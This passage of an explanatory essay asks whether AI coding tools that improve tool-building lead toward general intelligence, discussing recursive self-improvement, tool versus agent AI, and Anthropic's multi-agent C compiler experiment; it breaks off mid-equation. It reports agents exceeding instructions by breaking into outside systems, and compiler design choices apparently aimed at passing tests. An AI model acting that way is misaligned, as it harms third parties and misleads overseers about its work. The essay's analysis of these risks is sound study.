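# Whether AI Tools That Improve Tool-Building Are Steps Toward General Intelligence

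## The dispute and the terms it turns on

A tool-building tool is one that people use to make or improve other tools. A lathe cuts parts for other machines, and a compiler translates a programmer's code into instructions a processor can run. AI systems that write software now belong to this class, and some of the software they write is used to build the next AI systems. Researchers, companies and commentators disagree about whether this is a step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), the ability to do, or learn to do, most kinds of intellectual work at about human level or above.

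Sceptics argue that people choose the goals, judge the results and decide what to do next, while the AI system carries out the steps in between. On this view, a better tool lets its users do more of what they had already decided to do, and it remains a tool however good it gets. The factual premise is well supported. Current systems still depend on people to set goals, design experiments and decide which changes count as real progress, according to Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?*. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a RAND paper by Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), reports that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

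The opposing view accepts that premise but denies that the conclusion follows. A strong statement of this view is *When AI builds itself* (2026) by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and has a commercial interest in the matter. Anthropic considers what would happen if Claude never learned to choose good research problems. People would spend most of their time setting direction, a small share of the work, while Claude did the rest. Each researcher would direct far more work than before, and some of that work would improve Claude. Anthropic concludes that even this cautious reading "still implies compounding acceleration".

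Anthropic describes a feedback loop in which one improvement makes the next easier, faster or cheaper. The British government's AI Security Institute describes the same loop more cautiously in its *Technical primer* (2026), where it says that more capable AI can do more research, that this research can produce more capable AI, and that progress could slow down as well as speed up. The institute calls the growing delegation of research work to AI systems "AI R&D automation". Anthropic's argument is about speed. Faster AI research brings general intelligence nearer only if AI research is heading toward it, and that needs separate evidence.

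### Models, agents and scaffolds

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues, one fragment at a time. Its developers train it by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions fit a very large body of text. They usually train it further with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, an evaluator (a test or score) rates the attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

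AlphaGo Zero, which the AI company DeepMind built in 2017 to play the board game Go, is a clear example of reinforcement learning, though it was not a language model. As Scientific American recounts, it used no records of human games. It played itself millions of times, and within days it could beat the earlier AlphaGo versions that had beaten the best human players. The evaluator was the result of each game. Every stronger version was also a stronger opponent to learn from, so each improvement helped produce the next, but all the improvements were in playing Go.

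A language model by itself only produces text. To make it act, programmers wrap it in a scaffold, a program that gives the model tools, memory and a procedure. The scaffold sends the model a goal and a list of commands it may use. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and adds the output to the model's input, and the model writes the next command using that output. The loop continues until the model reports that it has finished or the scaffold reaches a limit on time or cost. A model running in such a loop is an agent, meaning that it takes many steps towards a goal without an instruction for each one.

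A scaffold, the program around a model, is ordinary code, so an agent that can write code can also rewrite its own scaffold without changing the model's weights. "AI improving itself" can therefore mean rewriting a scaffold or training a new model, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other.

According to Anthropic's account of its own work, between 2023 and 2025 its staff asked chatbots for short pieces of code and copied the output into a text editor. Coding agents then began to write and edit whole files, and by mid-2026 agents were running code themselves and delegating hours of work to other agents. Much more work now happened between one human decision and the next, though people still supplied the goals.

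### Good's argument and the step it assumes

The classic argument that machines might go on improving machines comes from the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, often cited as 1965, the volume's copyright date). Yampolskiy (2015) reprints the central passage in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concludes that an "intelligence explosion" would follow, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

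Good defines his first machine as already better at designing machines than any human being, and the passage doesn't explain how anyone would arrive at it. Good saw that as a separate problem, since sections on meaning, recall and cell assemblies (groups of nerve cells that work together) fill well over half of his paper. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky and the mathematician John von Neumann, whom Yampolskiy quotes alongside Good, set a similar condition. In Minsky's account, rapid evolution begins once people have written programs "with a genuine capacity for self-improvement". Von Neumann supposed that machines that build machines produce worse ones below a critical size, and that above it the process can become explosive. Yampolskiy also reports the objection that the process needs more-than-human ability to get started, which makes it a kind of Catch-22.

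The definition's second assumption, that the machine is general from the start, matters more for tool-building. Good reasons from a general machine to ever better machines, but the present dispute is about whether a system that is good mainly at writing software, with people directing it, can help bring about a general one. A weaker definition could require the first machine to surpass people only at designing machines. The chain could then begin with a narrow system, but Good's reasoning would no longer give any reason to expect the later machines to be general.

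A capable first machine also does not guarantee that the chain continues. The philosopher David Chalmers, whose version Yampolskiy summarises, made explicit the extra condition that increases in intelligence must bring proportionate increases in the ability to design the next generation.

### Three questions with separate answers

Both sides tend to conflate whether people direct the work, whether improvements compound, and whether the result becomes general. Improvements compound if each round raises the ability to make further improvements, whether that effect then fades, holds steady or accelerates.

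A system can run unattended without compounding or being general. For example, a network of calculators could pass sums from one machine to the next overnight. People choose the sums beforehand, but no one judges the results or decides what the network does next while it runs. Adding calculators produces more arithmetic but doesn't make the calculators better, and the network never does anything except arithmetic.

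A self-hosting compiler, which is written in the language it compiles, behaves differently. When programmers change it to produce faster code, they can use it to recompile itself. The new copy also runs faster, which shortens the next round of work. These improvements compound while programmers decide on every change, but the gains soon fade, and the program still only compiles code however many rounds it goes through.

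A hypothetical assistant could handle law, physics and household accounts as well as a skilled adult does, but do nothing until someone asks it a question. It would be general, and people would direct it. Answering questions would not change the assistant, so its abilities would not compound unless AI researchers used its answers to build a successor. That would create a feedback loop that runs through the researchers.

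The dispute is about that last case, and human direction alone does not settle it. A sceptic needs another premise to get from "people direct the system" to "the system will not lead to general intelligence". Choosing what to work on might itself be the missing part of general intelligence. Or people might be a bottleneck, a part of the work that does not speed up and so limits how much the whole can. The compiler is an equally difficult case for anyone who thinks that compounding is enough.

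### Why the definition of AGI matters

Whether a directed system can count as general depends partly on the definition in use. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under this definition, a system that waits for instructions is not AGI, however capable it is, so the sceptic needs no evidence to be right about directed systems. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) compares this definition with eight others and finds that most concern what a system can accomplish. The definitions differ widely. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, whose view the paper discusses, held that the leading language models of 2023 were already AGI because they could handle such a wide range of topics and tasks.

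Morris and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, propose to rate performance (depth) and generality (breadth) separately. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people who have the relevant skill, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard. To be rated at a given level, a general system must reach that level on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills, but it need not do physical tasks. The examples below are their approximate ratings from 2023, which later systems may have surpassed.

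| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | not applicable | calculator software, compilers | human-in-the-loop computing, such as Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | none |
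| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, Dall-E 2 | none |
| 4: Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
| 5: Superhuman | better than everyone | AlphaFold, Stockfish | none |

Morris and colleagues think their "Competent AGI" level best matches most earlier ideas of AGI, and it is close to the everyday sense of the term.

"Levels of AGI" grades autonomy on a separate scale, based on how people use a system. At "AI as a Tool", a person fully controls the task and hands over routine parts of it. At "AI as a Consultant", the system takes on a substantial role, but only when a person calls on it. The scale then rises through collaborator and expert to "AI as an Agent", which is full autonomy. Greater capability makes the higher levels possible but doesn't require anyone to use them, and the paper allows that people might build an AGI and choose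 not to run it autonomously. The same system could therefore be used as a tool for one task and as an agent for another, with no change in its generality.

This fits the dispute better than the OpenAI definition because it leaves the question of generality open to evidence. However, Morris and colleagues offer no benchmark and hesitate to fix what share of tasks a system must pass. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade generality in several steps, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) records their complaint that the original scheme allows only "narrow" or "general". That complaint matters for tool-building AI, whose abilities are likely to widen gradually from code to neighbouring kinds of work. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the levels, finds that existing tests don't cover the full breadth of human cognition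 and lack robust comparisons with human performance.

### Self-modification, self-improvement and recursive self-improvement

Yampolskiy separates three things software can do to itself. Self-modification changes the code without making it better, as when a computer virus rewrites itself to escape detection. Self-improvement makes a program perform better while its basic method stays much the same. His standard example is a genetic algorithm, which breeds candidate solutions and selects among them using a fixed score. Its gains usually shrink once it has found the easy ones. Recursive self-improvement requires the system to get better at improving itself. Buying more memory does not qualify because it doesn't increase that ability, but engineering a faster type of memory could.

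In 2015, Yampolskiy knew of no working software that recursively improved itself. Wen's survey of the field, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), reports that systems can now keep useful changes and, in limited settings, improve how they produce later ones. Wen finds no demonstration of reliably accelerating self-improvement, and warns that repeated optimisation alone does not establish recursive self-improvement.

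Authors also disagree about how much human involvement the term permits. The AI Security Institute and Anthropic use it only for AI development that needs no human intervention, in which a system designs and develops its own successor. Anthropic says this has not happened. Sarma and colleagues use it more loosely, for AI systems that contribute to their own improvement. OpenAI also appears to use it loosely. *RSI Is the New AGI* (2026) quotes the company as seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement" in today's systems. According to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck said at the launch of GPT-5 that the model foreshadowed a self-improvement loop, because one model helps generate training data for the next.

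The claim that recursive self-improvement has begun at a laboratory can be true under a loose definition of the term and false under a strict one. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, avoided this ambiguity by describing the present stage as "AI that improves bits of the next AI, with increasing autonomy", in a remark quoted by Scientific American. Yampolskiy used the term "indirect recursive improvement" for human programmers building better AI with steadily better software tools. He left out the word "self" because the programmers do not change.

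## How well the comparisons with hammers, compilers and pattern recognisers fit

People who call AI a tool usually have a particular kind of tool in mind, and each comparison gives a different reason to expect AI systems to stay limited. A hammer does nothing until somebody swings it. A compiler does a lot unattended, but only what the programmer's code specifies. A pattern recogniser, such as a program that sorts photographs, applies regularities it found in its training data. An AI system could escape one of these limits and still be subject to another.

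### Hammers, knives and hands

People often use the phrase "just a tool", but to make different points. Salon's *AI doomerism is misplaced* (2026) uses it to make a point about responsibility, that what matters, as with rockets and medicines, is who uses the technology and how. Brett Codes (2026), in *AI is not "just a tool"*, complains of hearing it from software developers, from journalists and in defences of AI-generated code in the Linux kernel. The education philosopher Gert Biesta, interviewed by Tubali in *The philosopher who wants schools to slow kids down*, is thinking of how narrow tools are. He says that a carpenter who thinks a hammer can do everything is a bad carpenter. He also thinks that AI cannot yet work out what is worth asking for, which is one of his reasons for treating it as a tool.

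Some critics object mainly to the word "just". Elavsky (2025), in *Stop saying that AI is just a tool*, agrees that AI is a tool but points out that even a hammer requires felled trees, mined iron and laws to protect workers, and that it changes the person who holds it. Brett Codes adds that a coding assistant is a paid product from companies whose decisions its users do not control. Someone could accept all of this and still think AI will never become general. The hammer comparison is relevant to that question mainly because a hammer needs a person to wield it.

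The historian Yuval Noah Harari denies that AI needs a person to decide how it is used. In his Davos talk in January, transcribed in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), he said that a person decides whether a knife cuts salad or kills someone, but that AI is "a knife that can decide by itself". In an interview that Infobae reported in July 2026, he said that an armed drone with AI can select its own targets and that AlphaGo found a way of playing Go outside the known strategies. He also suggested that an investor could give an AI system millions of dollars and tell it to make more, and he thinks only the law prevents this, since an AI system cannot hold a bank account.

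In each of these examples, people supply the goal. An army sends out the drone, DeepMind chose Go, and the investor asks for more money. The AI system then decides how to reach the goal. A knife can't do that, so Harari is right that the comparison fails, but these systems decide less than his wording suggests. A system can also choose its own means and still be very narrow, as AlphaGo was.

Coding agents are in a similar position. In June 2025 the programmer Simon Willison described how a skilled person who understands both the subject and the agent sets a clear task, and the agent then writes, tests and corrects code until it reaches a loosely defined "done" (Willison, 2025). The person is involved at the start and the end, whereas someone using a hammer has to direct every blow.

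OpenAI and Anthropic have reported that their agents exceeded their instructions several times in 2026, in some tests by breaking into the systems of outside organisations. This counts heavily against the hammer comparison, because a hammer lands where someone swings it, and nobody at either company intended these break-ins. Exceeding an instruction shows a gap in human direction, but it doesn't show that an agent is general, since a narrow system can also be out of control. A computer worm, for example, reaches machines that its author never had in mind, and it can do little except copy itself.

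### Whether people can wield automation

Rich Hickey, who created the programming language Clojure, has a different reason for thinking that "tool" is the wrong word. He published *"AI" is Not a Tool* on 11 October 2026, and Huahai (2026) replied the next day in *AI Is a Tool. Using It Well Takes Skill*. In Huahai's account, Hickey argues that language models are automation, because nobody can wield them. Wielding something takes intention, direction, feedback and expertise, which Hickey finds missing when people use language models. He also worries that people who outsource their work lose the chance to learn from it, for example when they accept a summary instead of reading the paper.

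Huahai shares some of the worry about learning but rejects the distinction. A compiler translates a program without anyone directing each operation, and a spreadsheet recalculates by itself. People still wield both by specifying the inputs, examining the results and deciding what to do next. A programmer can use a language model the same way, by asking it to explain unfamiliar code, checking the explanation against the source, testing a change it proposes, rejecting the change and asking again. Huahai admits that language models are unpredictable and sometimes don't follow instructions. But people judge tools partly by how predictable they are, and one that is hard to control is still a tool.

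Huahai seems to have the stronger argument about the word "tool", since compilers and spreadsheets are automatic and almost everyone calls them tools. But this wide sense of the word gives little support to a sceptic about general intelligence. Human direction more or less means specifying inputs, examining results and deciding what comes next, and it doesn't limit what happens in between. The head of a research institute does the same when she sets its questions and reads its reports. If AI systems are tools in this sense, a tool might do most of the work of inventing its own successor. Hickey's narrow sense would help the sceptic more, because close control by a skilled person does limit what a system can do, but many present uses of language models wouldn't count as tool use under it.

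### Tool AI and agent AI

An older version of this dispute began as an argument about safety. In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a critique of an organisation concerned with the dangers of AGI. Karnofsky (2012) complained that the institute simply assumed an AGI would be an agent pursuing goals in the world. His own model was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The driver can then follow it, change the settings or ignore it.

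Karnofsky wrote out the difference between a tool and an agent as two sets of instructions. Both begin by calculating which action would maximise some parameter, given existing data. A tool then shows the user that action and its likely consequences, while an agent carries it out. He observed that in most software the calculation is a separate step, so programmers can choose whether the program displays the action or carries it out.

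On this definition, a tool can be as intelligent as an agent, because they do the same calculation. In his influential defence of tool AI, Karnofsky thought that a "tool-AGI" was possible and should be the default picture of how AGI would work. He did not conclude, as someone might now, that being a tool would keep AI from becoming general.

Karnofsky's critics expected self-improvement to produce an agent. He replied that people could put a tool-AGI through a self-improvement process that stops after a set number of rounds, or at a set level of intelligence, and yields a new tool. But he doubted that the process would start early. Self-improving algorithms had not led to many "explosions" in software so far, and he expected the relevant abilities to arrive with strong AGI or after it. For tool-building to lead to AGI, at least some of those abilities would have to arrive before AGI.

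Another reply to Karnofsky was that rival teams would build agents anyway to gain power quickly. He accepted that this might happen but called it a security problem, to be solved by stopping people from launching unsafe agents. Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that the pressure is much wider, because ordinary competition would also push people from tools to agents.

The economic part of Gwern's argument treats the human user as a bottleneck. Suppose that people account for a share h of the time that each decision takes, and that the machine's part of the work becomes s times faster. The whole process then becomes faster by a factor of

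1 / (h + (1 − h)/s),

which can never exceed 1/h. In Gwern's example, human oversight takes up half of the time needed for an automated trading decision. However good the algorithm becomes, the firm can never trade more than twice as fast as before. A competitor who removes the overseer has no such ceiling. The gain from removing people also grows as the machine improves, so at some point it may be worth replacing them with an AI system that is worse in other respects.

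People may also stop adding much to the quality of the decisions. Gwern's example is "advanced chess", in which people and chess programs play as teams. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later, players who weren't grandmasters left most of the play to the program and picked among its suggestions. By about 2007, more and more games were decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick. Since then, the human contribution has shrunk mainly to preparing openings.

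Gwern also argues that agents learn better because they can choose what to learn from. A record of a robot arm's random movements would probably contain no successful grips, since a grip takes a long series of precise movements. An agent can instead try its best guess, see what happens and try something better. AlphaGo first learned to predict moves in human games, but it needed self-play to get from professional to superhuman level. Gwern concedes that agents are harder to build and can need far more computing power to train.

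Gwern has mostly been right about autonomy, as the shift from chatbots to agents in Anthropic's own work illustrates. Adding a scaffold was enough to turn something like Karnofsky's tool into an agent. But the economic argument, which explains why people would hand over control, would apply equally to a narrow system. A high-frequency trading program, for example, is a fast and profitable agent that only trades. According to the learning argument, agents have an advantage at whatever they practise, which may also be a single task. Gwern also lists Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which argues that narrow tools will win economically despite the benefits of agency.

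### Compilers and what the request leaves open

Most of these objections don't apply to the comparison with compilers, because a compiler already works without a person guiding it. The technology writer Anil Dash makes the case for this comparison in *Coding agents as the new compilers* (2026). Programmers once wrote in assembly, a notation close to the processor's own instructions. Dash recalls that when compilers and similar tools took over this work, some programmers checked the assembly that the tools produced, but stopped as they learned to trust them. He thinks the same may now happen to code itself. A team would write specifications, keep giving the AI system context, pay for enough extra attempts to make up for failures, and enforce tests, including human tests for which a named person is accountable. Nobody directing the work would need to read the code. *Agentic Coding* (Rizvi-Martel,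 2026) also describes agents as a new layer of abstraction, and compares distrust of them with distrust of earlier layers.

The comparison with compilers describes well how some people use coding agents, but it leaves out why people could stop checking compilers' output. A programming language's definition specifies what a valid program does. A compiler may reorder or delete operations to make the program faster, as long as the result still behaves as the definition requires. If the code breaks the rules of the language, the compiler normally stops and reports an error.

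English has no such definition. If someone asks for a website where customers can book a restaurant table, the request doesn't specify whether two parties can hold the same table, what happens when somebody cancels an hour beforehand, or whether a group of nine can book two tables for four. A programmer has to decide these things before compiling the program, whereas a coding agent has to ask about them or make up the answers. thudfactor's *Automating vs Delegating* makes a similar point: people automate tools but delegate to other people, whom they expect to fill in gaps, as language models also do. A compiler would report a syntax error, but a language model that has misunderstood just gets "weird".

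Pike's *AI Won't Eat Compilers* describes further differences between compilers and language models. A compiler should give the same result whenever it compiles the same program with the same settings, but language models are not reliably consistent. Companies run compilers so often that even one failure in a thousand would be far too many, and Pike puts the tolerable rate well below one in a billion. Compilers also need little computing power. Pike's laptop took about 35 seconds of processor time to compile the Lua programming language, which is roughly 20,000 lines of C. A compiler consists of small, well-defined passes, so engineers can find the pass that caused a fault.

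Pike argues against using a language model in place of a compiler. Dash instead proposes that a model write the code, which an ordinary compiler could still translate, so Pike's figures for speed and cost matter less to this proposal. Pike's point about consistency still applies, because a team that regenerates its software from the same specification may get a program that behaves differently in cases the specification doesn't cover.

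Pike writes that even the smartest person you know would make a terrible compiler, because people are bad at long, tedious work that has to be exactly right. He expects an AGI to have the same weakness. If he is right, people who use the compiler comparison to show that AI is limited can't treat being a poor compiler as evidence against general intelligence. A human programmer's job also includes filling in incomplete requests, and doing that well takes some knowledge of the program's subject, such as restaurants, as well as of code.

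### The Claude C Compiler

An experiment that Anthropic published in February 2026 shows in detail how much of a project coding agents can do and what people still have to supply. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler for the programming language C. He set them the task to test the limits of what the model could do.

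Carlini specified a compiler written from scratch in Rust, using no outside code except Rust's standard library. It had to optimise the programs it compiled, support several kinds of processor, be compatible with the established compiler GCC, and compile the kernel of the Linux operating system. He made a few design decisions, such as the general form in which the compiler should represent a program internally, but did not explain how to carry them out.

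The scaffold was simple. A short script started a new Claude session each time the last one ended. Each agent worked on its own copy of the code. To claim a job, it wrote a small text file naming it, so that the other agents would pick something else. When it finished, it merged its changes with everyone else's and deleted the file. No agent was in charge, and each decided for itself what to do next, usually taking what Carlini calls the "next most obvious" problem. He gave some agents special roles, such as removing duplicated code, writing documentation or criticising the design as an experienced Rust programmer would.

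Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. An agent works to pass its tests, so flawed tests lead it to solve the wrong problem. He found good test suites, watched for the agents' mistakes and wrote new tests to catch them. Late in the project, agents kept breaking old features when they added new ones, so he built automatic checks to block such changes.

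Carlini also had to intervene when the agents got stuck on the Linux kernel. Until then they had worked on many separate failures at once. The kernel was a single large task, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini added a test that used GCC as a reference, compiling most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random remainder with the new compiler. If the kernel worked, the bug was not in the files the new compiler had compiled. If it failed, the agent could compile some of those files with GCC instead to narrow the search. The agents could then fix different bugs in different files.

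The project took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000. It produced a compiler of about 100,000 lines. The agents generated 140 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), or about 1,400 for every line of the finished compiler, so most of their output was reasoning, tests and discarded attempts. The compiler could build a working Linux kernel for three families of processor and large programs such as the database PostgreSQL, and it passed 99% of most compiler test suites.

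It also had serious faults. The agents could not get it to produce small enough 16-bit code, which one family of processors needs to start Linux. The code came to more than 60 kilobytes, and Linux allows 32, so the compiler calls GCC for that step. Its own assembler and linker, which turn the output into a finished program, were still unreliable. With every optimisation on, the compiler produced slower code than GCC does with every optimisation off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these faults but largely failed, because new features and repairs kept breaking things that had worked. He concluded that the project had nearly reached the limit of what Opus 4.6 could do. Earlier models could do much less. Opus 4.5 could write a compiler that passed large test suites, but not one that could compile any large real project.

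*The Claude C Compiler* (Lattner, 2026) examines the published code and its history. Chris Lattner created LLVM, a widely used set of compiler components, and now works at Modular, which makes software for AI developers. He calls the compiler a milestone because the agents kept a large system coherent, where earlier AI tools had written isolated functions. But he found nothing novel in it. The design closely follows LLVM and GCC, and he compares it to what a strong undergraduate team might build early in a project. Several choices seem to him meant to pass the tests rather than solve the general problem, and he expects the compiler to do badly on programs unlike those in its test suite.

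Lattner also questions the claim that this was a "clean-room" project, meaning one whose developers have not seen the code they are imitating. The agents had no internet access, but LLVM and GCC were in the model's training data, and in his view Claude effectively translated large parts of them into Rust. He doesn't criticise Claude for this, since he learned from GCC himself, but it makes the project weak evidence of invention.

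The comparisons fit the experiment only in part. Unlike a hammer, the agents chose their own next jobs for two weeks. They turned a short specification into 100,000 lines and made nearly all of the choices along the way, so they were not compiling Carlini's request in any ordinary sense. But he set the goal, built the evaluator and found the way past the worst obstacle. The agents also built a tool for building tools, but it was worse than the ones programmers already had for free. It would not speed up anyone's next project, so there would be no gains to compound.

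### Pattern recognisers and stochastic parrots

Lattner describes language models as "distribution followers", which learn the patterns in a very large body of existing work and produce solutions near its centre. This is a careful version of the comparison with pattern recognisers, whose best-known form is the phrase "stochastic parrots", from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* by Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021). The paper also covers other dangers of ever larger language models, including their environmental cost and the biases in their training text. Bender, Gebru and colleagues argue that language joins form to meaning, but a language model trains only on text, which is form alone. On their account, the model learns which forms tend to follow which, so it strings words together without reference to what they mean. Human readers supply the meaning because they are used to assuming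 there is a mind behind a text.

The models of 2021 learned almost entirely by predicting text, so this was a fair description of their training. Developers have since added a great deal of reinforcement learning, which uses tests that give a model information not found in the original text. Bender and her colleagues could answer that a passed test is only one more signal, not a grasp of meaning, and no test score can settle whether they are right. Lattner's claim is easier to test, since a system that stays near the centre of existing work should do badly on problems unlike anything in that work.

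ARC-AGI-3 is a test designed with this in mind. It places a system in small, game-like environments where it has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all of the environments. The best AI score at the test's release in March 2026 was 0.50%, according to *ARC-AGI-3* by the ARC Prize Foundation (March 2026, revised in April). That score came from Claude Opus 4.6, which had written the C compiler a few weeks earlier. The pattern-recogniser view looks about right for that model, since it could build a large system of a kind that textbooks describe at length but scored close to zero on simple games it had never seen.

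The scores then rose quickly. The foundation reported 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 in *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026). Astra's score came from the standard scaffold, which the foundation treats as the like-for-like comparison. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a different scaffold that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. That difference of 37 percentage points came from the program around the model, so not all of the rise from 0.50% to 99.9% reflects growth in the model's abilities.

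Even so, a score of 62.7% is hard to explain if language models can only repeat familiar solutions. The companies may have trained their models on many similar games, making the test environments less unfamiliar than intended, and the scores alone can't rule this out. But the models would still be applying what they had learned to rules they had not met before, which goes well beyond repetition. The test covers only one kind of task, and the foundation says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI.

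Open problems in mathematics test novelty more directly, because there is no known solution for a model to have memorised. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has a FrontierMath set of 68 open problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős. In a run with a fixed budget, AI solved 2 of them. Unless an overlooked paper already contained the solutions, the answers were new, and even one new answer is enough to contradict the claim that language models never go beyond their training data. The low success rate is harder to interpret, because mathematicians have failed to solve these problems and most people would score zero. The result also depends on the budget, so it can't be used to estimate how many problems a longer search would solve.

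### Searching with a checker

A sceptic can accept the two solutions and still deny that they show any understanding. A program could propose a huge number of answers and let a checker throw out the wrong ones. If each proposal independently has a probability p of being right, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A program that is right once in a thousand attempts would have a 99.3% chance of at least one success in 5,000, and it would look brilliant to anyone who saw only the answers that passed the checker.

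This is a serious objection to treating every solved problem as a sign of insight, but it leaves p unexplained. If a proof is 1,000 symbols long and there are 50 possible symbols, there are 50^1,000 possible strings, and a program that guessed blindly would never find a proof in any realistic time. A program that succeeds once in a thousand attempts must already avoid almost all of the useless strings. Whether that counts as "understanding" depends on what one means by the word, but it is a useful ability, and human mathematicians also try things that fail.

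The objection is stronger for problems where people can't supply a way to check results, because this kind of search depends on one. The C compiler could be checked against test suites and GCC, and a proof can be checked against the rules of logic. Lattner argues that new abstractions, which he credits with most of the progress in compilers, can't be checked this way: "There is no test suite for an idea that does not exist." If he is right, AI systems could go well beyond their training data where an evaluator is available and stay close to it elsewhere. This limit matters for the route through AI research because some of that research is easy to score, such as making a program run faster, and some is not, such as deciding which line of research is worth a year of work.

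Work in the natural sciences is harder to score than a proof, and it can be hard to tell which ideas came from the AI system. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had helped to discover a novel enzyme system (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*). A group in Copenhagen disputed the credit, saying that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude (New York Times, *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, September 2026). Both accounts could be true, since Anthropic claimed only that Claude helped. But if the researchers had already given Claude the main ideas, Claude may have done little more than assemble them, as the pattern-recogniser view would predict. To count the enzyme as evidence against that view, one would need to know which of Claude's steps went beyond the group's findings.

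## When improvement compounds: the models

When tools are used to improve other tools, whether the gains shrink or grow with each round depends on how much each improvement adds to the next. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued since the late 1990s that self-improving AI could become very powerful very quickly, explained this with the example of an optimising compiler, which makes the programs it translates run faster.

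Yudkowsky's self-hosting compiler can recompile itself. The new copy runs faster but is no better at optimising, so it normally can't produce an even faster copy. An optimising compiler must not change what a program does, so the slow and fast copies turn the same input into the same output. When both compile the compiler's own source code, they therefore produce identical files, and every later round of recompiling repeats the result of the first.

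Yudkowsky's second example is a compiler with more possible optimisations than it has time to check, so it searches until time runs out and applies what it has found. A faster copy can search more and find more. Suppose that the original makes the program 20% faster, and that the gain is proportional to the amount of searching. The new copy does 1.2 times as much searching as the original, so its gain is 1.2 × 20% = 24%. The next copy does 1.24 times as much as the original and gains 24.8%. Later gains approach 25% but never exceed it.

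The limit follows from a short calculation. Let k be the gain from one unit of searching, here 0.2, and let the original compiler have speed 1. The next copy has speed 1 + k, the one after it 1 + k + k², and after many rounds the speed approaches

S = 1 + k + k² + k³ + ...

Multiplying S by k gives the same sum without its first term, so S − kS = 1 and S = 1/(1 − k). With k = 0.2, S is 1.25.

A larger k could still produce a large total. The speed levels off at twice its starting value when k = 0.5, and at ten times when k = 0.9. At k = 1 there is no limit, because each round adds as much as the one before, and the speed goes 1, 2, 3, 4. Above 1, each round adds more than the last. With k = 1.1 the speeds are 1, 2.1, 3.31 and 4.64, and growth settles towards 10% a round. Yudkowsky called the assumption of proportional gains unrealistic, and it probably overstates the compiler's gains, since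 a search tends to find the easy optimisations first.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asked the same question about AI and introduced it with the first nuclear pile. In the pile, k is the average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to. Enrico Fermi's team pulled out a neutron-absorbing rod in steps, and the neutron count rose and levelled off each time, much as the compiler's speed does, until k passed 1. At k = 1.0006, the count doubled every two minutes until they shut the pile down. It rose this slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late. If the prompt neutrons, which are released immediately, had given the same k on their own, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. The time each round takes can therefore matter as much as k.

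Yudkowsky described three views of k for AI. If it is below 1, easy discoveries run out quickly, and millions of artificial geniuses accomplish only a little more than one would. If it is slightly above 1, AI behaves like the world economy, which has grown roughly exponentially for decades, and gradually speeds up that growth. If it is far above 1, an AI system improves its own hardware and algorithms in quick succession, which people have never been able to do with their brains. He gave no measured value for k and wrote that nobody understood the subject well enough for a calculation like Fermi's.

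The science fiction writer Ted Chiang disputed the idea of an intelligence explosion in a 2021 New Yorker article, "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter". According to Olsen, in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, Chiang argues that such an explosion looks less plausible the more closely one examines its assumptions. Chiang also drew an analogy with bootstrapping, or compiling a compiler with itself. A reply, *Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter*, calls the analogy a good one but says he somewhat misinterprets the idea, including what it implies about how far people can know what a program does.

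*Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter* also objects to the size of Chiang's steps. Chiang doubts that a person with an IQ of 300 could work out how to raise somebody else's from 300 to 350. The reply suggests aiming for 301 and taking fifty such steps. But Yudkowsky's second compiler improves in every round, forever, and never becomes more than 25% faster. Small steps add up to a large total only if they don't shrink too quickly, and Chiang and his critic disagree about whether they shrink.

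### Research as a loop

Researchers differ from a compiler because they bring new work to the problem every year. Economists often describe research with a model that Charles Jones published in 1995. Applied to AI, it can take the form

dA/dt = c E^L A^(1 − B).

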